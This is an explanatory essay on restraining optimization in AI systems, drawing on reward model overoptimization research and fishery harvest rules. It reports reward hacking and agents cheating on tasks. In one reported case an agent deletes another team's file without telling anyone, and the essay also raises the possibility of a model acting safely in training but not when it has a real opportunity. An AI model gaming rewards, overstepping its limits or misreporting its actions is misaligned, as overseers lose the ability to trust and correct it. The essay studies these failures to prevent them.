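Developers can't safely train an AI by giving it real opportunities to seize power, so they can only train it on small gambles and hope that its caution carries over. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* by training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on low-stakes choices and then offering it astronomically large prizes. Before training, the model chose the safe option about 2% of the time.

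| Training method | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| Copying worked answers, with or without exact ties | about 70% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity directly | 39% |

The carry-over is surprisingly large, given that the stakes differed by up to 98 orders of magnitude. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it is still far too small for a failsafe. An AI that chose safely 70% of the time would have less than a 3% chance of choosing safely on all of ten independent occasions.

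*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tried describing a character to a model instead of drilling it on correct answers. The researchers gave one copy of the model first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", then trained a second copy to respond the same way without seeing the statements. The training prompts were open-ended situations and, unlike the test, included no menus of gambles.

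The results varied by model family. On versions of the test with a changed format, the best character-trained copies of two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time on average. Models trained directly on the original format did so between 46% and 57% of the time. For two Gemma models, direct training worked as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, and failed every question that tested whether it would still accept a gamble close to the intended limit.

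As a side effect, all four models became more likely to prefer immediate rewards, which could make deals more expensive. In the earlier example, an AI that discounted the future at 100% a year instead of 10% would need a wage of about $1 a day. More fundamentally, both studies measure answers to questions about imaginary money, and a misaligned AI could give the right answers in training but act differently when it had a real opportunity.

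Ordinary training already pushes models in this direction. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 language models and found that training for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty made them more risk-averse in economic tasks. They see benefits in this, but note that it can also discourage worthwhile risks.

### Keeping to a limit for 100 steps

Choosing a safe option once is easier than respecting a limit repeatedly. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on simple tasks lasting 100 steps, running each model ten times per task. At every step, they showed the model its past actions and the separate rewards and penalties those actions had earned.

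In one task, the model had to keep a single level near a target. It could raise the level but not lower it, while random changes lowered it by one unit per step on average. The model earned one point for each unit it added, and lost ten points per unit of distance from the target whenever the level was more than ten units away. Overshooting by 20 units therefore brought a 200-point penalty in the first step alone. In a harder version, the model had to control two levels.

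Another task resembled a fishery. The stock was capped at 20 units, and the more the model left, the more grew back. Under the published growth formula, taking 5 units a step from a full stock yields 500 over the run. Taking everything at once yields 20 units and then 1 a step, or 119 in total. A fourth task asked the model to build up two totals evenly, with diminishing returns on each.

Some runs went well from start to finish. In many others, the model behaved sensibly for tens of steps, then pushed a level far past its target, sometimes by growing amounts, or pursued one goal and neglected the other. This happened even though it had plenty of room left in its memory. Maximizing lost points, so the model wasn't exploiting a flaw in the reward.

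Pihlakas and Kuriakose think the escalation resembles the behavior of runaway optimizers. They also say it might be self-imitation, in which a model continues a pattern from its own earlier answers regardless of the consequences. If so, shortening or summarizing the history might help more than changing the objective. They identified the failures partly by reading the logs, and the two models are far weaker than those available in late 2026, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often current agents would fail.

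## Does weaker optimization improve results in trained AI systems?

Developers of language models already hold back optimization in three common ways. A KL penalty keeps a trained model close to the model it started from. Early stopping ends training while the proxy score is still rising. In best-of-n sampling, a system writes n answers and returns the one with the highest score, and developers can weaken the optimization by keeping n small. In each case, developers accept a lower proxy score, hoping for a better result on the true objective.

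### Measuring how far a model has moved

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the reference model gives an answer y the probability π₀(y) and the trained model gives it π(y), the divergence is

KL = Σ π(y) × log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The divergence between the two models is zero when they behave identically. Its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits, when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A 0.1-quantilizer makes every action it keeps ten times as likely, so its divergence from the base distribution is log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

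With a KL penalty, training maximizes

(average proxy score) − β × KL

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) × exp(score/β). A large β therefore leaves the reference model almost unchanged, while a tiny one turns it into a maximizer.

For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n, provided no two answers tie. Rank the reference model's answers by score and let u be an answer's percentile, from 0 to 1. The best of n random answers has percentile u with density nuⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

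KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

That comes to 1.4 nats for 10 answers, 3.6 for 100 and 8.2 for 10,000. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, credits Beirami and colleagues with proving that the formula is an upper limit in general, so ties can only reduce the divergence. Best-of-n, unlike a KL penalty, also limits each answer to at most n times its original probability, as a quantilizer does when q is 1/n.

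### True reward rises and then falls

The best-known measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). The researchers needed far more ratings than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a large reward model in place of human judgement and called its ratings the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the large model. Then they optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies, using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n, and tracked the gold reward.

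The gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n, this formula fitted the results:

gain = d(a − bd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

It has the same hump shape as the Schaefer model's curve for long-run catch, with d in place of the fishing rate, but the researchers chose that shape only because it fitted their data. The next table uses invented values, a = 1 and b = 0.2.

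| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 |
| 22,000 | 9.0 | 1.20 |

Stopping at 150 answers instead of 1,400 gives up only 4% of the gain, and it saves nine-tenths of the computation.

Larger reward models and more training data led to higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than guessing, so optimizing against them could gain little at any strength. Larger language models gained less from optimization but peaked at about the same divergence.

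The KL penalty let the model reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence but did not improve the gold reward, so it had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a limit of 5 nats, for example, would restrict reinforcement learning more.

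The optimizer's curse alone doesn't explain the fall in gold reward. If the noise in the proxy were independent and normally distributed, a higher proxy score would still mean a higher gold reward on average. A fall requires a different kind of error, such as one that grows towards the top of the scale.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that overoptimization also occurs when a language model is trained directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fit these methods when GPT-4's judgments were used in place of the true reward. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

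### How much pressure can the data support?

A proxy trained on more comparisons should tolerate more optimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much more. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a fraction p of all answers relevant. With M comparisons and a divergence budget of K nats, the gain over the reference model can't exceed

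σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit, so the divergence budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If every answer were relevant to every prompt, 600 comparisons would support a budget of about 7 nats, and 300,000 would support about 13. This 500-fold increase in data would raise the limit on the gain by only 37%.

They tested the predicted effect of data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, choosing among up to 8,192 answers per prompt. Each proxy's best gain closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the exact curve is less certain than the slow growth. Human preferences and actual policy training remain untested.

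The theory predicts that results level off as optimization increases. It assumes an ideal proxy that correctly adjusts its estimate of each answer's value, so optimizing further neither helps nor hurts. Gao and colleagues measured a drop when they used trained proxies, which have errors of their own.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, looked for the best setting directly. They proved that as n grows in best-of-n, the average true reward changes direction at most once. It can keep rising, keep falling, fall and then rise, or rise and then fall, in which case the only peak is the best setting.

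Suppose an answer's true value equals its percentile on the proxy, except that the top 1% of answers are worthless. The best of n answers is then worth

n/(n + 1) × 0.99ⁿ⁺¹

on average. That is 0.49 for a single answer, 0.81 for the best of ten and 0.36 for the best of 100. With 100 answers, the chance that at least one comes from the worthless 1% is already 63%, and the proxy will always prefer it.

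Their method, HedgeTune, takes a sample of answers that have both a proxy score and a true score. If t(u) is the true reward at percentile u, it solves

∫ t(u)(1 + n ln u)uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

for n, which is where the average true reward stops rising. In the example the solution is about 9.5. The method can also tune a softer version of best-of-n, which picks among the n answers at random but favours high scores.

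In one of their tests, the proxy was accurate except on the top 5% of 60,000 answers, which it ranked in reverse order. Once n reached about 50, the tuned soft version earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. In another test, some of the trained proxies conflicted with the true reward at every level of optimization pressure, and the best setting was to leave the reference model unchanged.

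HedgeTune needs true scores for calibration. A developer might get them from an expensive judge and then use a cheap proxy for daily work, but the judge can also be wrong. The developer also has to measure the peak again if the language model or the kind of question changes.

### Staying where the score is reliable

A proxy usually looks sensible because it tracks the true objective during ordinary behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a few self-driving cars that regulate traffic on a highway. The true objective is short journeys for everyone, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, journeys are shorter when average speed is higher. An agent trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so that highway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps never moved.

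Call the correlation between the two rewards κ (kappa), measured on the behaviour of a trusted base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that a new policy's gain in true reward is at least

(proxy gain − √((1 − κ²) × χ²))/κ

with both gains in standard deviations. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new policy has moved. For each situation and action, take the ratio of how often the new policy produces it to how often the base policy does. Averaging that ratio over the new policy's behaviour and subtracting 1 gives χ².

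Suppose κ is 0.8. A policy that raises the proxy by 0.9 with a χ² of 1 is guaranteed to improve the true reward by at least 0.375. If further training raises the proxy gain to 1.5 but χ² to 9, the guaranteed minimum drops to −0.375, so the policy may be worse than the one it replaced.

The chi-squared penalty penalizes rare behaviour much more heavily than the usual KL penalty does, and it also covers the situations an agent ends up in as well as its choices in each one. This second difference mattered in a simulation of blood-sugar control, where the proxy emphasized the cost of insulin. An agent that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range.

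The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
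| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

In every task, training without a penalty did much worse than not training at all. The usual KL penalty prevented this, but in the pandemic and glucose tasks it did not really improve on the base policy. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, penalizing actions and penalizing situations are equivalent, which may be why the simpler penalty on actions has worked reasonably well for language models. An agent that works through many steps is closer to the glucose case.

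The figures are somewhat flattering, because each column uses the penalty strength that turned out best by the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that nobody can choose it that way in practice. Their own method trains the agent against the worst true reward that is consistent with a given κ. In standard deviations, the gain in that worst case is

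κ × (proxy gain) − √(1 − κ²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

For the first policy in the example, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.375 to 0.46. Across the same five tasks, their agents had better worst-case rewards than agents trained with the chi-squared penalty, and similar true rewards. In the chatbot task, combining several reward models improved only slightly on the base policy.

That comparison favours the new method, since it scores agents on the quantity the method maximizes. Liu and colleagues also varied κ after training, and their agents still had higher average rewards over a wide range of values. But κ is unknown in practice, and they had no principled way to choose it. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose. The guarantee doesn't cover situations that the base policy never reaches. Some of the earlier agents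 had visited such situations because the network that estimates the divergence hadn't trained long enough to detect them.

### Errors that a KL penalty doesn't catch

A KL penalty depends on the average change in behaviour, so a very rare change adds little to the penalty even if it is extreme. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that this can make the penalty completely ineffective when the proxy's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size increases.

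Suppose the chance that the proxy overrates an answer by more than t points is 1/t². Errors above 1,000 points then occur once in a million answers. A policy that produces such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, gains at least 10 points of average score with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. With errors above a million points, producing them once in 100,000 answers gives the same gain, and the divergence drops to 0.00015 nats. By producing larger errors less often, the policy can keep its high score while the penalty shrinks towards zero.

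Such a policy almost always does what the reference model would do, so its true reward barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", which sounds worse than it is, because the optimization merely achieves nothing. The rare answers could still do harm that the analysis leaves out. Chi-squared is more reliable here, staying at about 100 in both versions of the example, but it would also fail with an even heavier tail. Selecting only answers above a very high score has the same problem, since nearly all of them score that high by error.

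The result reverses when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. If the true value also has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit, so restraint only lowers performance.

To see which case applies, they examined two open reward models using tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous result. They also searched for texts that the larger model greatly overrated. Producing the best of these 1% of the time would have added more than 13 nats of KL divergence for a gain of about 0.02 points, so any sensible penalty would have outweighed the gain.

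That is reassuring for those two reward models. But real errors are probably not independent of quality, and the tail could be much heavier for an agent rewarded for something like trading profits. Capping the reward removes this particular failure.

### Goldilocks' law

These results concern particular proxies and kinds of error. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a more general argument. Its result mentioned earlier, which it calls Goldilocks' law, is that a sufficiently limited agent can beat the status quo.

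The underlying model has a designer, an agent and an environment the agent has learned to control, and only outcomes count. The paper illustrates two kinds of ignorance, first with a robot running an untrained network, which falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The second example is a superintelligent robot pursuing a randomly chosen goal, which might rearrange the whole world to achieve it. In the model, a result is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between these two outcomes.

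Full maximization fails because the designer can't know in advance which outcomes will be achievable. The agent in effect goes down the proxy's ranking until it reaches an outcome it can bring about. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, the agent will typically pass over about a million of them first, so the proxy has to rank safe outcomes highly all the way down. The information it needs is therefore at least

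(1/chance that an outcome is achievable) × (a factor that grows with the bits needed to identify one safe outcome)

For a coding agent, the paper suggests terabytes for a single outcome, multiplied by millions or billions.

For the intermediate case, the agent starts from P₀, an even mixture of the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. It then chooses the mixture P that maximizes

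λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(P‖P₀)

where λ is the optimization pressure. At λ = 0 it stays with P₀. As λ rises from zero, the true reward initially changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the proxy's valuation of the policies and their true value. If the proxy is even slightly better than chance at telling good policies from bad, a little pressure helps.

Suppose two policies look equally good in advance, but one is actually worth 0.6 and the other 0.4. Choosing at random yields 0.5 on average. If the proxy scores the better policy 1 and the other 0, an agent with a λ of 1 chooses the better policy 73% of the time, which yields 0.546 on average.

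The main theorem on catastrophe assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Real preferences aren't independent in this way. Someone who dislikes one house fire dislikes the others too, and the reward models that Gao and colleagues trained were useful for answers that weren't in their training data. A second theorem groups similar outcomes together, but it assumes that the agent generalizes perfectly within a group and not at all between groups. The paper argues that the amount of information needed would still be enormous, and leaves more realistic cases to future work.

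Goldilocks' law guarantees only that a suitable proxy and level of optimization pressure exist. It doesn't show how to find them, how large the improvement would be, or whether a designer's existing proxy would work.

### A score that makes any pressure harmful

Wahi's illustration shows how much depends on the proxy. A model can produce five outputs, and two faulty scores each misjudge some of them.

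| Output | Probability | True reward | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Score A is nearly right about the three common outputs and badly overrates the two rare ones. Score B is right or nearly right about everything except the most common output, which is worthless. Without any selection, the average true reward is 0.31. Best-of-n changes it as follows:

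| n | True reward with score A | True reward with score B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0 |

Optimizing with a KL penalty gives similar results. With score A, the true reward rises to about 0.67 as the penalty weakens, then drops to 0.40 at the weakest penalty Wahi tried. With score B, the true reward falls from the start.

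Weaker optimization improves on strong optimization in both cases, but with score B it is best not to optimize at all. A designer could discover this from a modest sample of ordinary outputs with known true rewards, because score B has a correlation of −0.43 with the true reward. Score A would easily pass the same test, with a correlation of 0.93. Its errors lie in outputs that make up only 4% of the sample, and they dominate the results only when optimization pressure is high.

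Wahi also tried a method that limits what the optimizer can reach, meant to resemble rewriting a prompt within a fixed budget. This helped with score A, where it ended at 0.60, but not with score B, where it ended at 0.04, because the output that score B overrates was common from the start.

A proxy score can also rise without any real improvement or obvious damage. Wahi describes a deployed system in which one change to a prompt raised an AI judge's pass rate from 23% to 80%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

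### How often current agents cheat

Agents on the market in late 2026 differ widely in how often they exploit a flawed measure. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report how often 20 models cheated while completing ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs. In one run, an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

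Such rates depend on what counts as cheating and on how well the testers can detect it. The UK's AI Security Institute counts actions that break a task's rules or go outside its scope, and uses a language model to look for them in records of each run. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats these rates as lower limits because the model can miss cases.

The Gray Swan figures don't show whether weaker optimization is responsible for the low rates, because they don't separate the effect of restraint in training from the effects of better reward signals or direct training against cheating. Even an agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs has about an 80% chance of cheating at least once over 200 independent tasks of the same kind.

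## What can designers of mild optimizers take from harvest rules?

Five practices from fisheries could change how designers restrain AI systems. Experiments on language models already support one, which is to build several models and see how much they disagree. The case for the other four rests more on argument than on experiments.

### Measuring error by disagreement

Ralston and colleagues found that successive stock assessments disagreed about twice as much as their own error estimates implied. Reward models can also disagree more than their test accuracy suggests. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks, starting from five language models that differed only in their random seed. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But in two of the tasks, two reward models built on different language models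 picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time.

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles of five, using a gold reward model as Gao and colleagues had. They tried using the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. They also repeated the tests with a quarter of the training labels wrong, to imitate disagreement among human raters.

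With best-of-n sampling, ensembles raised the final true reward by about 30% over a single reward model when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. Noisy labels still led to overoptimization with the plain average, but not with the two cautious methods. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods also needed a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which considerably reduced its performance.

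Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences and got more modest results. In one test on summaries, the chosen answer beat the original model's answer 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble built on one language model, and 90% with an ensemble built on five. The ensembles didn't prevent errors that all their members shared. About 8% of the assistant answers in the preference data were lists, but after training against an ensemble, roughly 50% of the model's answers were, and summaries doubled in length.

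Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how much shared error matters. If J evaluators have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth this many independent ones:

J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ)

In one test, four evaluators were about as informative as 1.5 independent ones. Under this formula the correlation would be about 0.56, and even an unlimited number of such evaluators would be only as informative as 1.8 independent ones. Treating the four as independent and estimating their error from how much they disagreed would understate the error of their average by a factor of about two and a half. Nobody can detect the error they share from the scores alone, because if every evaluator overrates an answer by the same amount, the scores look exactly as they would if the answer were that much better.

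The P* formula has a counterpart here. If errors follow a bell curve and disagreement measures them correctly, subtracting one standard deviation from the average score corresponds to a P* of about 0.16. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes a system that ranks items shown to users and subtracts only a hundredth of a standard deviation. That corresponds to a P* of 0.496, which leaves almost no margin.

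The evidence for subtracting a margin from the average score is mixed. Coste and colleagues found that cautious scores helped when labels were noisy, but Eisenstein and colleagues found little difference between cautious scores and the plain average. Afrin and Shihab found no method that clearly chose better answers than the average. The case for building reward models independently is strong, and much stronger than the case for any particular margin.

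### Tightening restraint as warning signs grow

A sloped harvest rule lowers the fishing rate as the stock shrinks, whereas designers usually fix a quantilizer's q or a KL penalty in advance. They could instead adjust either setting in response to a warning sign, such as disagreement between reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agreed less about the ranking of answers as reinforcement learning went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

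Suppose a designer allows a divergence of 3 nats while disagreement is low, which for a quantilizer means a q of 0.05. Once disagreement passes a trigger, the allowance falls linearly to zero at a limit. Halfway between the trigger and the limit, the allowance is 1.5 nats and q is 0.22. At the limit, the quantilizer can only imitate. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) describes a related approach that penalizes each answer according to how uncertain its reward is.

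An ecological simulation in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* illustrates the benefit of varying the response. An ecosystem deteriorates steadily towards a tipping point, and a manager can pay to slow or reverse the damage. A fixed effort that exactly offset the deterioration left the system close to the tipping point, and chance shocks eventually pushed most runs past it. A trained agent spent nothing while the system was healthy but raised its effort steeply near the tipping point. It spent more at first but came out ahead later, and only 3 of its 100 runs deteriorated so far that it gave up on them.

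That agent could observe the state of the ecosystem, while a designer may be relying on a warning sign that doesn't change as the problem gets worse. The reward models all gave higher scores to lists, so disagreement among them gave little warning of this bias, much as steady catch rates hid the decline of northern cod. Limiting optimization more tightly when warning signs appear seems sensible, but at least one of the signs should come from outside the ensemble, such as people checking a random sample of answers.

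### Limiting speed as well as the target

A fixed catch of 90 tonnes, below the maximum sustainable yield, can still destroy the Schaefer stock after a few bad years. A satisficer with a modest fixed target could do similar damage. Suppose an agent has to free 90 gigabytes of shared storage every week. The storage holds 300 gigabytes of abandoned files, and users abandon another 60 gigabytes each week. After ten weeks the backlog is gone, and the agent can meet its target only by also deleting 30 gigabytes a week of files people still want. If it instead deleted a fifth of the abandoned files each week, it would free 60 gigabytes a week indefinitely. Like a manager with a fixed fishing rate, it would have to recognize what it was allowed to take.

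A fishery can survive a modest fixed catch target. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses a fixed catch below the maximum sustainable yield as a baseline in a simulated fishery, and the stock doesn't collapse. The risk from a fixed target depends on how far the stock can fall before anyone revises the target.

Speed limits can also backfire, as they did in Zahner and colleagues' simulated sablefish crash. A speed limit for AI should therefore apply to increases in optimization pressure but not to decreases. Small steps alone don't prevent overoptimization. Coste and colleagues trained their models with proximal policy optimization, which changes a model in small increments, and the models still overoptimized. A speed limit helps only if someone checks the results between steps and can stop the process. Nobody appears to have tested this as a defence against overoptimization,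 so it is the most speculative of the five ideas.

### Testing the whole cycle where the truth is known

Experiments with a gold reward model do for AI part of what management strategy evaluation does for fisheries. They should include the evaluator's errors, because in Coste and colleagues' tests the plain average of the reward models' scores would have looked safe if the labels had not been noisy.

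Those experiments trained the reward models once, but developers often collect new ratings and retrain them. *The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) shows how repeated learning can make decisions worse. A simulated manager chooses between two models of a fish stock by comparing their forecasts with each year's survey. Model 1 forecasts badly, but its growth curve peaks at the right stock size, so quotas based on it are nearly perfect. Model 2 follows the true growth curve closely but peaks at too small a stock.

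The manager starts out 99% sure of model 1, switches to model 2 after one year of data, and then overfishes. Later surveys keep matching model 2's forecasts, so nothing seems wrong. Boettiger puts the loss at 58% of what the manager would have gained by using model 1 throughout. With 42 candidate models, the loss was 32%. Boettiger constructed the example to show that this can happen, so it isn't evidence of how often it does.

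Developers face the same risk if they choose a reward model by its accuracy on ordinary answers. They could instead optimize a system against each candidate and compare the results, but they would need an independent judge. Eisenstein and colleagues found that a judge trained on the same preference data as the reward models detected less reward hacking than an outside judge did.

A trustworthy judge is hardest to find when answers can't be checked objectively. Afrin and Shihab compared two judges from different model families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems, but −0.21 on open-ended questions. The argument for testing the full cycle is strong for any task with a known right answer. For other tasks, developers have to build an artificial truth to test against, and a method that passes that test may still fail with real people.

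### Agreeing on the rule before the results arrive

*AMPLE* (Scott, Yao and colleagues, 2022) describes interactive apps that let people try out harvest control rules before agreeing on one. Organizers of national workshops around the western and central Pacific have used the apps to help develop harvest strategies. AI developers could write down before training how strong the penalty will be, what evidence would make them stop, and who may overrule the decision. They could also copy the American division of labour, in which scientists estimate the error and a council decides how much risk to accept.

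Agreeing in advance also guards against the optimizer's curse. Suppose a team tests ten equally good penalty strengths once each and reports the best result. On average, that result will be about 1.5 standard errors too high. Fixing the choice in advance, or testing the winner again on new data, removes the bias.

The cod quota of 1989 and the mackerel quota of 2026 suggest that an agreement's effectiveness depends on its enforcement. A rule can also be wrong, as Boettiger's example shows, so its designers should specify when and how people will review it. This lesson concerns human institutions in both fields, so it is easier to apply to AI than one about fish biology, but little direct evidence shows how well it works in AI development.

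### Reinforcement learning on fishery models

Chapman, Xu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* that environmental managers and computer scientists can learn from each other's methods. Fishery simulators are a practical place to start because they take little computing power to run, their true dynamics are known, and fisheries scientists have already worked out good harvest rules to compare against. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* comes with an open library of such simulators that any standard learning agent can use.

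Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Inform Harvest Control Rule Design*, simulated walleye, a freshwater fish that anglers catch in Alberta's lakes. In about one year in 40, the stock produces 10 to 30 times as many young fish as normal. Each year a survey measures the stock with a typical error of 10%, and a rule then sets the fishing rate.

The researchers compared a constant rate, Canada's default sloped rule, a sloped rule with optimized settings, and two neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. One network received only the survey's estimate of the stock, and the other also received the average weight of the fish. They tested each rule on three objectives: the largest total catch, a steady catch, and a catch of trophy fish (those more than ten years old). The table gives average scores over 500 runs of 1,000 years each, and scores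 are comparable only within a column.

| Rule | Total catch | Steady catch | Trophy fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Canada's default sloped rule | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| Optimized sloped rule | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Network, stock estimate only | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Network, stock estimate and average weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

For total and steady catch, the networks did no better than an optimized sloped rule. For trophy fish, the network that received the average weight as an input scored about 30% higher than any other rule. Its policy was to stop fishing after a large group of young fish arrived, wait until they had grown, and then fish very hard for a short time.

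The default rule did poorly. Its full rate is the best constant rate, 13% a year when the aim is total catch, and its slope only ever lowers that rate. The optimized rule also cuts back when the stock is small, but it allows up to 63% when the stock is large. The benefit of varying restraint seems to come from allowing heavier fishing when conditions are good. A designer who only adds restraints to an already cautious AI system may likewise lose performance.

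The search was also imperfect. The optimized sloped rule got a lower trophy score than the constant rate, but a sloped rule can imitate a constant rate, so a perfect search would have found one that scored at least as well.

In *Pretty Darn Good Control*, Montealegre-Mora and colleagues compared a trained network with a constant fishing rate and constant escapement on four models of increasing complexity. With one species, the network learned constant escapement. With three species and one fishery, all the methods did about equally well. The network did better only when fleets caught two of the three species, because it could reduce fishing on both when their unfished predator became scarce. In both studies, then, heavier optimization helped when the standard rules left out something that mattered.

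Neither study tested a network in a world that differed from its training simulator. *Pretty Darn Good Control* varies the model's parameters, by up to about 20% in a typical case, but retrains the network for each new version. It leaves biased models to future work and suggests training one agent on many different models. Boettiger's example comes closer to such a test, although it uses classical optimization. In it, the best possible policy for a slightly wrong model overfished the stock.

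*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* also applied its agent to historical records of Argentine hake from 1986 to 2014. The agent would have set quotas below the actual catch in every year and eventually closed the fishery. Nobody can know whether the stock would have recovered, and a simple escapement rule would probably have closed the fishery too.

### Comparing a maximizer, a quantilizer and a satisficer

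The Schaefer model is enough for a small version of the comparison. Every agent estimates that r is 0.4 and K is 1,000 tonnes, and chooses among 15 fishing rates from 0.02 to 0.30, in steps of 0.02. The maximizer chooses 0.20. A quantilizer with a q of 0.2 and a uniform base distribution chooses at random among 0.18, 0.20 and 0.22. A satisficer with a target of at least 75 tonnes a year accepts any rate from 0.10 to 0.30, so its choice depends on where it starts searching. A cautious manager fishes at 80% of the estimated best rate, or 0.16. The table shows the long-run catch in tonnes a year.

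| True r | Maximizer | Quantilizer | Satisficer, lowest rate first | Satisficer, highest rate first | Cautious manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100 | 99 | 75 | 75 | 96 |
| 0.3 | 67 | 66 | 67 | 0 | 75 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 6 | 50 | 0 | 32 |

The quantilizer barely improves on the maximizer, because the model is wrong about all the high-scoring rates at once. The manager does better by knowing that fishing too hard is more dangerous than fishing too little. A quantilizer would need a safer base distribution. If it chose among ten rates from 0.01 to 0.10, perhaps taken from a well-run fishery, it would average 72 tonnes when r is 0.4 and 50 tonnes when r is 0.2.

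This example tests only estimation error, which isn't what quantilizers are for. A fuller test could include a flawed objective as well:

1. Use the three-species model as the real sea, and reward the agents only for their catch. The true objective would also count the survival of the unfished predator.
2. Train the agents on a simpler simulator with the wrong growth rates, and give them biased surveys.
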